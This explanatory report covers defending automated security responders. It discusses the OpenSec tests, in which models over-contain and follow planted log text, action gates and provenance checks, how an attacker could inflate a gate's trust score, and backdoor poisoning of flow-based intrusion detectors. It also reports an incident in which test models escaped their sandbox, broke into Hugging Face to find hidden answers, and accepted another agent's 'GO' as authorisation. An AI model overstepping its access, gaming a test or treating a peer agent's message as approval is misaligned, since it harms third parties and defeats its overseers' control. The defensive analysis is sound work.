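These calculations assume that nobody is causing false alarms on purpose. In an allergy attack, the attacker can trigger the alarm at will, so the 1% false-alarm rate no longer applies to the chosen target. The second check helps only if the attacker cannot also write the evidence it uses.

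### OpenSec

Language-model agents do not normally calculate a threshold before they act, so their caution has to be measured by experiment. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested it with simulated incidents in which the attacker continues the attack during the investigation. A language model controls the attacker, which follows a fixed sequence: it sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to copy it out.

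A second model acts as the defender and has 15 steps. At each step it can search logs, read an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit its report. Every incident includes text planted to mislead the defender, and each piece of evidence is labeled untrusted, corroborated or verified. A fixed program scores only the containment actions the defender carries out, not those it recommends.

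Barnes first tested four models on 40 incidents each and later added four more. His article *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) reports the results for all eight.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with false containment | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% |
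| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (added later) | 97.5% | 60.0% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 (added later) | 52.5% | 45.0% | 26.7% |
| Opus 4.6 (added later) | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (added later) | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% |

The original four models made at least one false containment in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted, so the errors came from containing other things as well. Most containment actions were still right. GPT-5.2 took about 45 wrong actions for every 100 right ones, and Opus 4.6, the worst on this measure, took 79.

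The last column shows the share of containment actions for which the model had first fetched trusted evidence about the target. For the original four models, this was 37.5% to 54.2%. When GPT-5.2 made mistakes, it tended to isolate the machine that the attacker might move to next and to block harmless billing and human-resources sites. Barnes thinks these errors came from general expectations about attacks rather than evidence from the incident. An attacker who knew of this tendency could exploit it.

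Much of the reason Sonnet 4.5 looks more careful than GPT-5.2 is that it acted less often. It contained something in 25 of the 40 incidents, and 18 of those included a false containment. In the other 15, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and submitted a report without containing anything, and the attacker reached the final stage, copying data out, every time.

The scoring's main weakness is that missing a real compromise loses no points. A correct containment earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, so by the rule above, a model trying to maximise its score should act when p exceeds 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33%, however much harm an outage or a theft would do. The penalty is also capped at one point for each type of action, so after two wrong isolations, further ones lose no more points. Barnes deliberately left out a penalty for missed containment to bring out excessive action, and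 suggests adding one in later training.

The total score is therefore a poor guide to whether a responder is safe to deploy. In the paper's 3 February 2026 version, the three models that made false containments in at least 90% of incidents all scored higher than Sonnet 4.5, which made them in 72%. Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the score. It made a false containment in 70% of incidents and contained only 47.5% of the real targets.

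That version gave false-containment rates of 72% to 97% for the original four models, much higher than the rates in the table. Chance alone can't explain so large a gap, so the exact percentages probably depend heavily on the set-up. The ranking of models also deserves caution. According to the OpenSec (2026) leaderboard, Barnes capped each response at 600 tokens (word fragments) and left reasoning at its default setting. Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not.

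The two newest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, looked up trusted evidence most often and also made false containments in the most incidents. This is possible because the evidence measure records only whether the model fetched trusted information about the target, not whether that information justified containment. Requiring a log search before every isolation would not be enough to prevent false containments.

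These two models were also the easiest to mislead. Barnes counted a model as misled when its action used a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in the planted text. Planted text disguised as a security advisory or a normal log entry misled Opus 4.6 in 45% of incidents and Sonnet 4.6 in 42.5%, against 15% to 25% for the other six models. Crude commands worked in at most 7.5% of incidents. Barnes expects attackers to use such text to make defenders shut down their own systems, which would be a text-based allergy attack.

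OpenSec covers one kind of intrusion and has no human analysts for comparison. Every incident contains a real attack, whereas in the example above almost all alerts were harmless. The results therefore show how well a model picks its target once an attack is under way, but not how often it would act when there is no attack. Barnes does not appear to have published results for any model released after February 2026. Canale's newer test of Gemini 4 measured wrongly closed alerts rather than wrong containment.

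### Abstaining when predictions disagree

A responder that acts too readily needs a way to recognise when it is unsure. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, propose using disagreement among the model's own predictions as the signal. Their system works in a loop:

1. The language model proposes several candidate actions. The experiments used three.
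2. For each action, the model predicts how much longer recovery would take afterwards.
3. The system calculates a consistency score between 0 and 1, which falls as the predictions spread apart. The score can also take account of constraints, such as keeping a service available to customers.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains.
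5. After abstaining, it gets feedback on the action it would have picked, either from an expert or by trying the action in a simulated copy of the network. It adds the feedback to the model's input and starts again.

The consistency score is exp(−βV), where V is the variance of the predictions and β sets how quickly the score falls. Hammar and colleagues used β = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 remaining steps give a score of about 0.55, so the system would abstain. If the predictions are whole numbers, the system acts only when all three are identical.

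The threshold guarantees a limit on the chance that the system acts when the action it picks is wrong. An action is wrong if it would not shorten the expected recovery, such as isolating an unrelated server. The defender first collects cases in which the system would pick a wrong action, then sorts their consistency scores and sets the threshold high enough to exclude nearly all of them. With 100 cases and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 96th lowest score. A new wrong case from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of 101 positions among the old scores, and only five of those are above the threshold. The chance that the system acts on it is therefore 5/101, or just under 5%.

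This limits how often the system acts when its preferred action is wrong, but not the share of executed actions that are wrong, which is what the network's owner would care about. Suppose half of the preferred actions are wrong, and the system acts on 5% of those and 20% of the correct ones. One in five of its executed actions would then be wrong, even though the guarantee holds. As with the detector above, this share depends on how often the preferred action is wrong.

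The guarantee also assumes that the test cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. An attacker who designs an incident to fool the responder breaks that assumption. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee, because the system keeps generating sets of candidates until one passes, and each new set is another chance for a wrong action to pass.

Agreement also doesn't show that the model is right, so the method is better suited to catching when the model is confused than when it has been deceived. A convincing cover story in the logs could lead it to the same wrong conclusion every time, and GPT-5.2's tendency to block billing sites might produce very consistent predictions.

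Hammar and colleagues also prove a limit on the feedback loop's regret, which is the total amount by which the chosen actions fall short of the best one. Over K rounds with A possible actions, regret grows no faster than √(A K ln K), up to a constant, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the model updates its beliefs like an ideal statistician and that the feedback is an unbiased numerical measure of time saved, but the feedback in the experiments was a written explanation of why an action would or would not work.

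Hammar and colleagues tested the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets, using a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters. It took 12 actions on average to recover, compared with 16 for the best of three larger models, all now old. When the system could not abstain, the share of wrong actions rose from 2% to 6%. It requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. They present the system as support for a human operator, not a replacement.

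### Trying actions in a copy of the network

Later work ran real commands in a digital twin, a working copy of a network. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, copied the relevant machines, services and settings of a five-server network. In a cloud system, a defender could build the copy from snapshots. A language model proposes recovery actions, which the system runs in the copy, ruling out any that fail. Across three attacks, the system recovered the network in about 90% of runs. General-purpose models did so in less than 75% of runs, and two earlier agent designs in between 50% and 65%.

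*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) tested a second form of checking in a larger setup of about 33 components. The system guesses what the attacker did and replays that attack in a copy of the network. If the effects do not match the real alerts, the model gets one chance to revise its guess. This raised detection of one attack step, gaining extra privileges, from 15% to 65% of attempts. In the simplest of three attack scenarios, though, the revised guesses still missed 40% of the attacker's actions on average. Across the scenarios, the system recovered the network in 86% to 90% of trials, compared with 60% to 72% for the best general-purpose model in each.

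Both teams also measured success inside the copy, so the results do not show what happens when the copy differs from the real network, for example because it lacks an old application that depends on the server being isolated. The tests also show more about whether a command works than whether its target is compromised. A command that isolates a healthy server may run perfectly in the copy. To catch the mistake, the copy would have to include the people and services that need that server, and the test would have to count the harm to them. Neither study reports a false-containment rate.

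Planning in the larger test took between 80 and 107 minutes on average, while carrying out the chosen commands took less than two and a half minutes. A copy of this kind can help a defender clean and reconnect servers, but breakout times average 29 minutes, so the first decision to isolate a server has to come much sooner.

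## Limiting what a deceived responder can do

Filters, better models and second checks all make a responder less likely to reach a wrong conclusion, but it can still be fooled. Another defence is to let the model only propose actions and leave the decision to an action gate. The gate is ordinary software between the responder and its tools that allows each proposed action, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

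The idea is much older than language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the reference monitor, which Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every access to a protected resource. It works only if no access can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

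Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the input, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. The database could then no longer execute the input as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, because their instructions and data are both ordinary language. The two therefore have to be separated later, where the model's output turns into an action.

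Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a gate that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out banking, messaging and office tasks while reading text that contained injected instructions. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then targeted the only part of Progent that relies on a language model, which updates the rules, by presenting the harmful action as a step that someone had already authorised. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they caution that its softer wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack itself may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

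They did not test an attack that uses only actions the gate permits. Such attacks are the most worrying for a responder, because isolating a server is part of its normal job and may also be what the attacker wants. A gate on actions also doesn't protect against a misleading summary. It can stop a responder from wrongly closing a case only if closing a case counts as an action, as it did under the fixed rule in Canale's test.

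### One action through a gate

In the React2Shell example, the responder has detected a web server fetching a file from an unfamiliar address and proposes to isolate the server. The steps below combine checks from several systems in this section. The form in the first step comes from Agent-Lock, the gate that Addington designed for SOCs.

1. The model fills in a form with the type of action, the target, the justification, the risk level, the evidence and a plan for undoing the action. Each piece of evidence refers to a particular log entry. The gate rejects a form with missing or malformed fields.
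2. The gate looks for the action on a list of permitted actions. "Isolate host" is on the list, and "run this command" is not.
3. The gate checks that the target is a valid machine name or address, and that it appears in the evidence the responder retrieved.
4. The gate looks up the server in the asset register, which records how critical each machine is and who owns it. It also checks for planned maintenance that could explain the odd behaviour.
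5. The gate fetches the cited log entries and checks their provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have altered it. A process record from the EDR software counts for more than the words of a web request.
6. The gate counts how many machines the responder has isolated recently, and works out whether losing this one would cut off the login system or the SOC's own monitoring.
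7. If every check passes, the gate builds the command from a fixed template, runs it and records the decision.

These steps limit the harm if the server is not compromised, but none of them establishes that it is. An organisation can use the containment threshold to decide which machines need stronger evidence before containment.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) lets its responder take only reversible actions, such as ending a login session, without human approval. Wiping data or destroying a credential needs a person's consent. For each action, the responder must also write a script that lets an analyst reverse it with one click. But the same model writes this script and may have been deceived, so the gate should check the script as strictly as the original action or build it from a template. Even a reversible action can cause lasting losses, since reconnecting a payment server does not recover the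 sales lost while it was disconnected.

### A closed list of actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a responder whose model can request only six actions: blocking an address, killing a process, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a script that the management software supplies.

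The model never writes a command. If its output includes a request to block an address, the management software checks that the address has the right format and inserts it into the firewall command for Linux, Windows or macOS. Further checks confirm that the finished command uses an approved program and contains no characters that could start a second command. The software also limits the number of actions per cycle and imposes a waiting period before repeating an action on the same target.

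This design would stop the kind of attack in Shah's tests, where models copied planted commands from a log. The attacker can still influence which action the model picks and which target it names. The format check accepts the address of the company's own gateway as well as the attacker's. The list of actions also includes deleting a file, which *SENTINEL-RL* would presumably reserve for a person.

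Koutidis and colleagues tried the system on three staged attacks. Across 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions:

- For password guessing, it proposed 36 blocks of the attacker's address, all correct.
- For a remote-control program, it proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The researchers say the format check would have rejected this.
- For the misuse of a stolen account, it never proposed disabling the account. It proposed blocking the attacker's address four times.

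The researchers count the last case as a contained failure, because blocking an address is a permitted action. But the attacker could have kept using the stolen account from another address. The closed list made the model's mistake less dangerous without correcting it. The system ran in manual mode throughout, so all 41 proposals waited for approval and the software carried out none. The test therefore gives no direct evidence of how the checks perform when the system responds automatically.

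The second layer is a guardrail proxy, a program that screens everything passing between the responder and its model. It uses NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit. One model call checks the input for injected instructions, a second produces the analysis, and a third checks the answer for personal data and details of the internal network. Koutidis and colleagues tested the proxy on 200 adversarial texts and 1,000 harmless log lines.

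| Set-up | Adversarial texts detected | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 seconds |
| Full proxy | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 seconds |
| Simple pattern filter, then full proxy | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model first, full proxy only for texts it suspects | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 seconds |

The last set-up, called a cascade, is fast because most log lines are harmless and never reach the proxy. But the small model also labelled many of the adversarial texts harmless. When the researchers had the proxy recheck everything the small model had labelled harmless, detection returned to 95.0%. This took an average of 3.64 model calls per request, more than the three needed without the small model.

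A 14-second delay matters little if a person has to approve the action anyway, but an investigation that needs 20 calls would take almost five minutes. All the tests ran on one Apple desktop-class chip, so faster hardware would shorten the delay.

The detection rate is weak evidence that the proxy would catch the attacks most likely to fool a responder. Of the 200 adversarial texts, 150 were requests for harmful material, taken from three general chatbot jailbreak benchmarks and placed in realistic log formats. The other 50 were similar requests disguised by methods such as encoding or lookalike letters. None was a false explanation of a fault, like those that got past the commercial filters in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. A request for harmful material looks out of place in a server log, whereas a note that the site's engineers approved a debugging tool does not. The proxy's weakest result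 is consistent with this concern. It caught only 80% of the undisguised requests from one benchmark, HarmBench, because it judged the other ten to be ambiguous.

### Protected machines and action budgets

Agent-Lock goes further than a closed list because it also checks the target and the responder's recent actions. It sorts machines into tiers by importance. Tier 0, the top tier, contains systems such as domain controllers, which handle logins for a whole network. The gate blocks any disruptive action against a Tier 0 machine, whatever the evidence.

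Addington tested it with GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times. The cases were 20 real threats, 15 harmless oddities, 10 logs containing prompt injections and 5 forged logs that implicated the company's own machines. He made the cases by adding invented SOC details to network traffic from a public dataset.

| Result | No gate | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out against a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
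| Wrong or destructive action on a harmless oddity | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action after an injection or forged log | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The gate added an average of 54 milliseconds to the two to five seconds GPT-4 took to produce an answer, and it wrongly blocked 6% of valid actions. Most of the benefit came from checking content, and checking format alone prevented few errors. This makes sense because a deceived model can still format its output perfectly.

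In a separate run, Addington switched off the check on the source of the evidence, and 8 of the 10 injections succeeded. This seems inconsistent with the table, where only 22% of the injection and forged-log cases went wrong with no gate. The two tests presumably counted success differently or ran under different conditions. The check plausibly reduces successful injections, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

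Addington tested only Agent-Lock's checks on single actions, but also describes rules for sequences of actions. One of them escalates to a person when the responder takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. An attacker who can control the pace of these actions could provoke three a minute, or 180 an hour, without triggering this rule. Agent-Lock therefore also limits the number of disruptive actions for each machine and account over a set period. But an attacker could provoke false alarms until the responder reaches this limit, so that the response to the real attack has to wait for a person.

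Another sequence rule keeps the monitoring and login systems reachable. Agent-Lock maps the connections these systems depend on and blocks any series of actions that would cut one of them off. This can catch harm that a check on the target alone would miss. For example, an ordinary network switch might not be in Tier 0, but isolating it could stop logs from reaching the SOC.

### What the safety proof leaves out

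Addington also offers a proof that no action the gate allows can disrupt a Tier 0 machine, even if an attacker has manipulated a log entry. The gate decides by looking up the target's tier in the asset register and the type of action in its rules. A false log entry can change what the model proposes but not the register or the rules, so the gate still blocks any disruptive action against a Tier 0 machine.

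The proof assumes that the attacker manipulates at most one log entry per decision, but it would hold for any number because the Tier 0 rule does not use the logs. It does require that the attacker cannot alter the gate's code or the register, and it needs two further assumptions that are harder to satisfy.

The first is that the register labels every Tier 0 machine correctly. Companies add, rename and repurpose machines constantly. Agent-Lock copies the register once an hour and may then cache a label for another hour. If an administrator turns an ordinary server into a domain controller, the gate could treat it as ordinary for almost two hours, or indefinitely if nobody updates the register.

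Agent-Lock treats unregistered machines as Tier 0, so the responder cannot isolate them. This prevents accidental outages, but it also protects an attacker who connects an unregistered laptop or starts a new virtual machine inside the network.

The second assumption is that each action has only its expected effects. But shutting down a host computer also stops any domain controller running on it as a virtual machine. The reachability rule might catch this if the map is complete. The safeguards also depend on which actions count as disruptive. Addington's examples are isolating or shutting down a machine, revoking a user and changing access rules. Blocking an address is not among them, although blocking a domain controller's address at an internal firewall could stop people from logging in.

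Even if every assumption holds, the proof covers only harm that the responder causes. Fast containment may matter most on a domain controller, because an intruder who takes one over can control accounts across the network. The Tier 0 rule forbids containment there, however strong the evidence is. In Agent-Lock's published procedure, a blocked action produces an error message and a log entry, and only an escalated action alerts a person. A safer rule would escalate a well-supported proposal to act against a protected machine, and meanwhile let the responder take smaller steps, such as blocking the attacker's outside address.

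### A trust score that an attacker can raise

For machines below Tier 0, Agent-Lock allows a disruptive action only with evidence from a source whose trust score is above a set threshold. Each source, such as a field in a particular log, has a score between 0 and 1. In Addington's test, the injections failed because they arrived in the User-Agent field, which had a low score.

The scores change with experience. After each incident, Agent-Lock moves the score t towards 1 if the evidence proved good and towards 0 if it proved bad:

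new t = (1 − η)t + η after a good outcome

new t = (1 − η)t after a bad outcome

The learning rate η sets how far each outcome moves the score. Suppose a source's score starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. After n good outcomes in a row, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. The score is 0.897 after 15 good outcomes and 0.907 after 16, so it takes 16 to cross the threshold.

An attacker can supply those outcomes. Suppose they launch 16 small but genuine attacks from rented machines, and each leaves an accurate trace in the same log field. The responder blocks the machines, and later investigation confirms that it was right each time. The attacker has lost 16 disposable addresses, but the gate now accepts a seventeenth entry that falsely implicates a business partner's address.

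One bad outcome would then lower the score from 0.907 to 0.817, but six more good outcomes would bring it back above 0.9. Even that small penalty applies only if someone discovers and records the mistake.

Addington proves that bad outcomes can only shrink the set of actions the gate allows. However, good outcomes enlarge the set, and the proof does not limit how far an attacker can exploit that. The underlying problem is that the score measures how often a source has been right, while security depends on who can write to it. A simple fix would be to cap the score below the threshold for every field that outsiders can write to. AIOpsShield's mapping step finds such fields and could supply the list. Even without the cap, Tier 0 machines would stay safe from false containment because their rule ignores trust scores.

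### Tracing each target to its source

A stricter approach is to check where each part of a proposed action came from. Nguyen proposes this as a defence against what he calls actuator hijacking, in which text in a log causes an automated SOC to take a harmful privileged action.

Nguyen tested this on a working system in which the model's decisions went straight to a firewall. The defence, provenance-bound gating, requires every argument of a privileged action to come from a trusted field that software has extracted from the data. The model may not take an address from free text or from its own reasoning about that text. Without the defence, the attacker succeeded in three of eight scenarios. In one of them, the responder blocked the network's own gateway, which would cut off traffic passing through it. With the full defence, none of the eight attacks succeeded. The test covered one model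 in one installation, and eight scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate.

The check has to apply to each argument of a tool call separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) demonstrates this with a tool that sends messages. A user may choose the recipient and let the agent fill in the body from an outside document. The same call becomes an attack if the document also chooses the recipient. A check on the call as a whole must either block the legitimate message or allow the attack. Similarly, a suspicious web request can be a good reason to isolate a server, but text inside the request should not determine which server.

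*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) puts the provenance check outside the model, because asking the model to respect provenance labels is not enough. The gate blocks any action that has an unknown type or no recorded provenance.

The gate should also look up the log entry itself to establish provenance, rather than rely on the model's account. In Addington's sample code, the gate reads the source's name from the first piece of evidence in the model's proposal, where a deceived model could name a trusted source. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) reports that a gate stopped every injected call while the records it relied on were intact, but that 25% of attacks succeeded in 240 trials in which the attacker forged authorisations.

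Some gates work out an argument's provenance by comparing its text with earlier data. *AGATE* (2026), which examined 153 attack records, identifies two problems with this method. An agent may rewrite a value, so that "web-03" in the log becomes "web-03.example.com" in the command and no longer matches. An agent may also have good reasons to reuse outside content, but the gate blocks it from doing so.

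A correctly extracted field can still contain a value the attacker chose, such as the finance director's username in a series of failed logins. The gate must therefore have a record of which fields outsiders can fill in, as well as which software extracted each field.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) proposes a simpler rule that every target must appear in the evidence the responder retrieved during its investigation. This would block an address that the model invented or remembered from its training, but not one that an attacker wrote into the logs. The rule therefore works best alongside a check on who wrote the evidence.

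In PocketAgents, a manifest file lists the actions each agent may request and what its report must contain. The software already enforces the list of actions and the format of the report, but not yet the rule about targets, which Barbieri and colleagues checked only after each run. One obstacle is that the same machine can appear under several names, so the software must first recognise that those names refer to one machine.

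In 13 of 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack, the agent blocked the attacker's control server between 26 and 76 seconds after the investigation began, and the attack spread no further than the first machine. Every block had the right target. In one case, the attacker's traffic and the company's monitoring data used different ports on the same outside address, and the agent blocked only the attacker's port.

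In four of the other five trials, the gate rejected the agent's final answer because it lacked a properly formatted report. The fifth agent submitted a valid report that did not confirm an attack. In all five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. One of the rejected agents had written eight well-formed reports earlier but left the report out of its final answer. Barbieri and colleagues defend the strict rule because an earlier report might rest on evidence that the agent later rejected. But refusing an action is safe only if another response follows, such as a SOC asking the model to correct the format or alerting a person at once. The trials included no harmless activity, so they do not show how often PocketAgents would block legitimate traffic.

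### When nobody has deceived the model

Checking the provenance of an agent's data cannot prevent every bad action, because an agent can also exceed its task without any outsider misleading it. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each exercise required a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The models had no direct internet access, and their only network route, according to an earlier statement by OpenAI (2026), was an internal server for installing software packages. The models exploited unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)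 reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to cheating that training had rewarded and partly to persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other.

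The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test and the models' task was to attack software. In a later test, using the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The event does not show how often a responder would do something similar. But a responder has many privileges from the start, while those models had to break into systems to gain theirs. A responder that cannot get an intruder out of the network might try increasingly drastic measures.

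A gate should therefore apply the same limits whether or not there are signs of deception, and those limits should depend on the task. *CyberLLM* (2026), a design for protecting vehicles, gives each task a declared objective and keeps a fixed list of actions that serve it. If the objective is only to investigate, its guard refuses any change to the system, even when the evidence is genuine and the change would be acceptable in another task. A separate model also checks whether each action fits the objective, and it can block actions on the list but cannot allow any that are not.

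Approvals need similar protection. During the OpenAI incident, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. In a responder with several agents, the gate should accept approvals only through a channel that none of the agents can write to.

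The incident also illustrates the old requirement that nothing may bypass the monitor. The package server was a permitted route, and its flaws made it a way out. A gate that checks every request to isolate a machine is no use if the responder can reach the firewall by another path. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, responded to the incident by advising organisations to give agents the fewest permissions they need, require approval for high-impact actions and make sure people can reverse them.

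Monitoring can catch some of what a gate misses. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The company now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models of similar or greater ability use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

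Safeguards can also block the defenders, as happened when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters rejected the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A guardrail proxy like that of Koutidis and colleagues could fail in the same way. Its false-alarm rate of 0.1% was measured on ordinary log lines, but a responder in the middle of an intrusion has to read the attacker's commands.

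## Poisoning the data a responder learns from

An action gate can block a harmful action, but it has nothing to check when the responder proposes no action. An attacker can cause this by corrupting the data a detector learns from before the incident. If the detector learns to treat the attack as normal traffic, it never raises the alert that would start an investigation.

### Who can write to the data

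A responder may learn from six kinds of material, and outsiders have some influence over all of them.

| Material | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Captured network traffic | Anyone who can send traffic to a monitored system |
| Malware samples | Anyone who can upload a file to a sample-sharing service or leave one on a monitored machine |
| Analysts' verdicts | Analysts, anyone who takes over their accounts and, indirectly, anyone who can mislead them |
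| Outcomes of the responder's own actions | An intruder who can change how a machine behaves after the action |
| Memory of past cases | The responder, which may be summarising text that an attacker wrote |
| Retrieved documents | Staff who edit internal pages, and outside authors of threat reports and feeds |

Each example used to train a detector has features, such as the length of a connection, and a label, such as "benign" or "botnet". An outside attacker can supply features just by sending traffic. The label is harder to control because it usually comes from an analyst, a rule or another detector. The attacker has to mislead that source, break into the system that stores the labels, or use a clean-label attack, which alters only the features.

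Responders can also produce wrong labels even when no attacker tampers with their data. A system that saved every closed case as an example of harmless activity would have learned from the 19 attack cases that Flash-Lite wrongly closed in Canale's tests. A responder can also learn the wrong lesson from the results of its actions. Isolating a machine stops its suspicious traffic whether or not the machine was compromised, so a responder that treats the drop in traffic as success will learn to keep isolating machines that were never compromised.

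### What the attacker wants

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, divide poisoning into three categories:

- Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything. A detector might miss so many attacks and raise so many false alarms that the SOC switches it off.
- Targeted poisoning changes the result for particular inputs. For example, the detector might treat one company's server as harmless whatever it does.
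- A backdoor changes the result for any input that contains the attacker's trigger. The detector might catch every botnet except those that space their packets in a certain way.

Indiscriminate poisoning is the easiest kind to notice. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested it on five detectors for networks of connected devices. These detectors update themselves with every new record. Mislabeling 40% of the training records cut accuracy from 90% to 19% for one detector and from 94% to 29% for another.

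Two detectors that were not robust still stayed at 94.2% accuracy, apparently because they had learned nothing that the poisoned data could corrupt. Their precision and F1 scores, two other measures of correctness, are exactly what a detector would get by giving every record the most common label.

Nwokoye and colleagues also tried a defence called adversarial training, which adds deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data. With no attack under way, it sharply reduced the accuracy of four of the five detectors. When every original label was wrong, one detector reached 91% accuracy with the defence, probably because the data had only two classes, so mislabelling a wrong label restores the right one. A real attacker would corrupt far fewer labels, so this result is weak evidence that the defence would work in practice.

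### A backdoor from a few hundred records

Planting a backdoor takes much less poisoned data. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network that classifies flows. A flow is a statistical summary of one network connection, with features such as duration, packets per second and the gaps between packets. They used a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow and poisoned four kinds of attack traffic: botnets, password guessing, and denial-of-service attacks from one machine or from many. They assumed an attacker who can alter some training records but cannot see inside the model.

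They report effective backdoors with as little as 0.001% of the training data poisoned, or 100 records in ten million. How well a backdoor works at that level depends on the trigger and the type of attack. The table gives their password-guessing results before and after the repair described below.

| Training data poisoned | Records in ten million | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
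|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 200 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 100% | 1% |

With this trigger, 100 poisoned records gave the attacker roughly a one-in-four chance of success, and 500 made the attack succeed every time. Triggers based on time, such as the total gap between packets, almost always worked at the lowest poisoning levels tested, while those based on packet rates needed more poisoned records. But when Spelter and colleagues poisoned two packet rates together, average success approached 100% even at the lowest level. Accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97% in the two-feature tests, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

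Timing is also a practical trigger because attackers control how fast they send packets. The experiment made this look easier than it is, since it changed only one or two features of a record. An attacker who slows down real traffic changes its duration, packet rate and the gaps between packets at once. The attacker also has to get the altered records into the training set with the wrong label, and the small percentages do not measure how hard that is.

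### Finding the backdoor and removing it

Spelter and colleagues look for the trigger one feature at a time. For each feature, they search for the smallest change that makes the model classify most attack flows (for example, 80%) as benign. They try adding a fixed amount to the feature, replacing it with a fixed value, and copying values from real benign flows.

This search is not enough, because a clean model is also sensitive to some features. In one test, the researchers poisoned the rate of packets sent back by the server, but that feature ranked only 21st by the size of the change needed.

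They therefore train a second model to serve as a clean baseline. It has the same structure but learns from a small, carefully checked part of the data that the defender trusts. The researchers run the same search on both models and compare the results. For each feature, let a be the difference between the models in the smallest change needed, and b the difference in the highest attack success rate. They divide each by the largest such difference for any feature, so both lie between 0 and 1. The feature's score is:

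score = (a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3

When the researchers poisoned flow duration, that feature had the largest difference in the change needed, so its a was 1. Its b was 0.88, giving it a score of 1.07, while the next feature scored 0.67. The poisoned packet rate that had ranked 21st also came first under this method.

In a third test, however, the poisoned feature came second, at 0.89, to an unpoisoned feature at 0.91. The paper nevertheless says that the poisoned feature stood out in every scenario. Both features describe packets travelling in the same direction, so an investigator would still have looked in roughly the right place.

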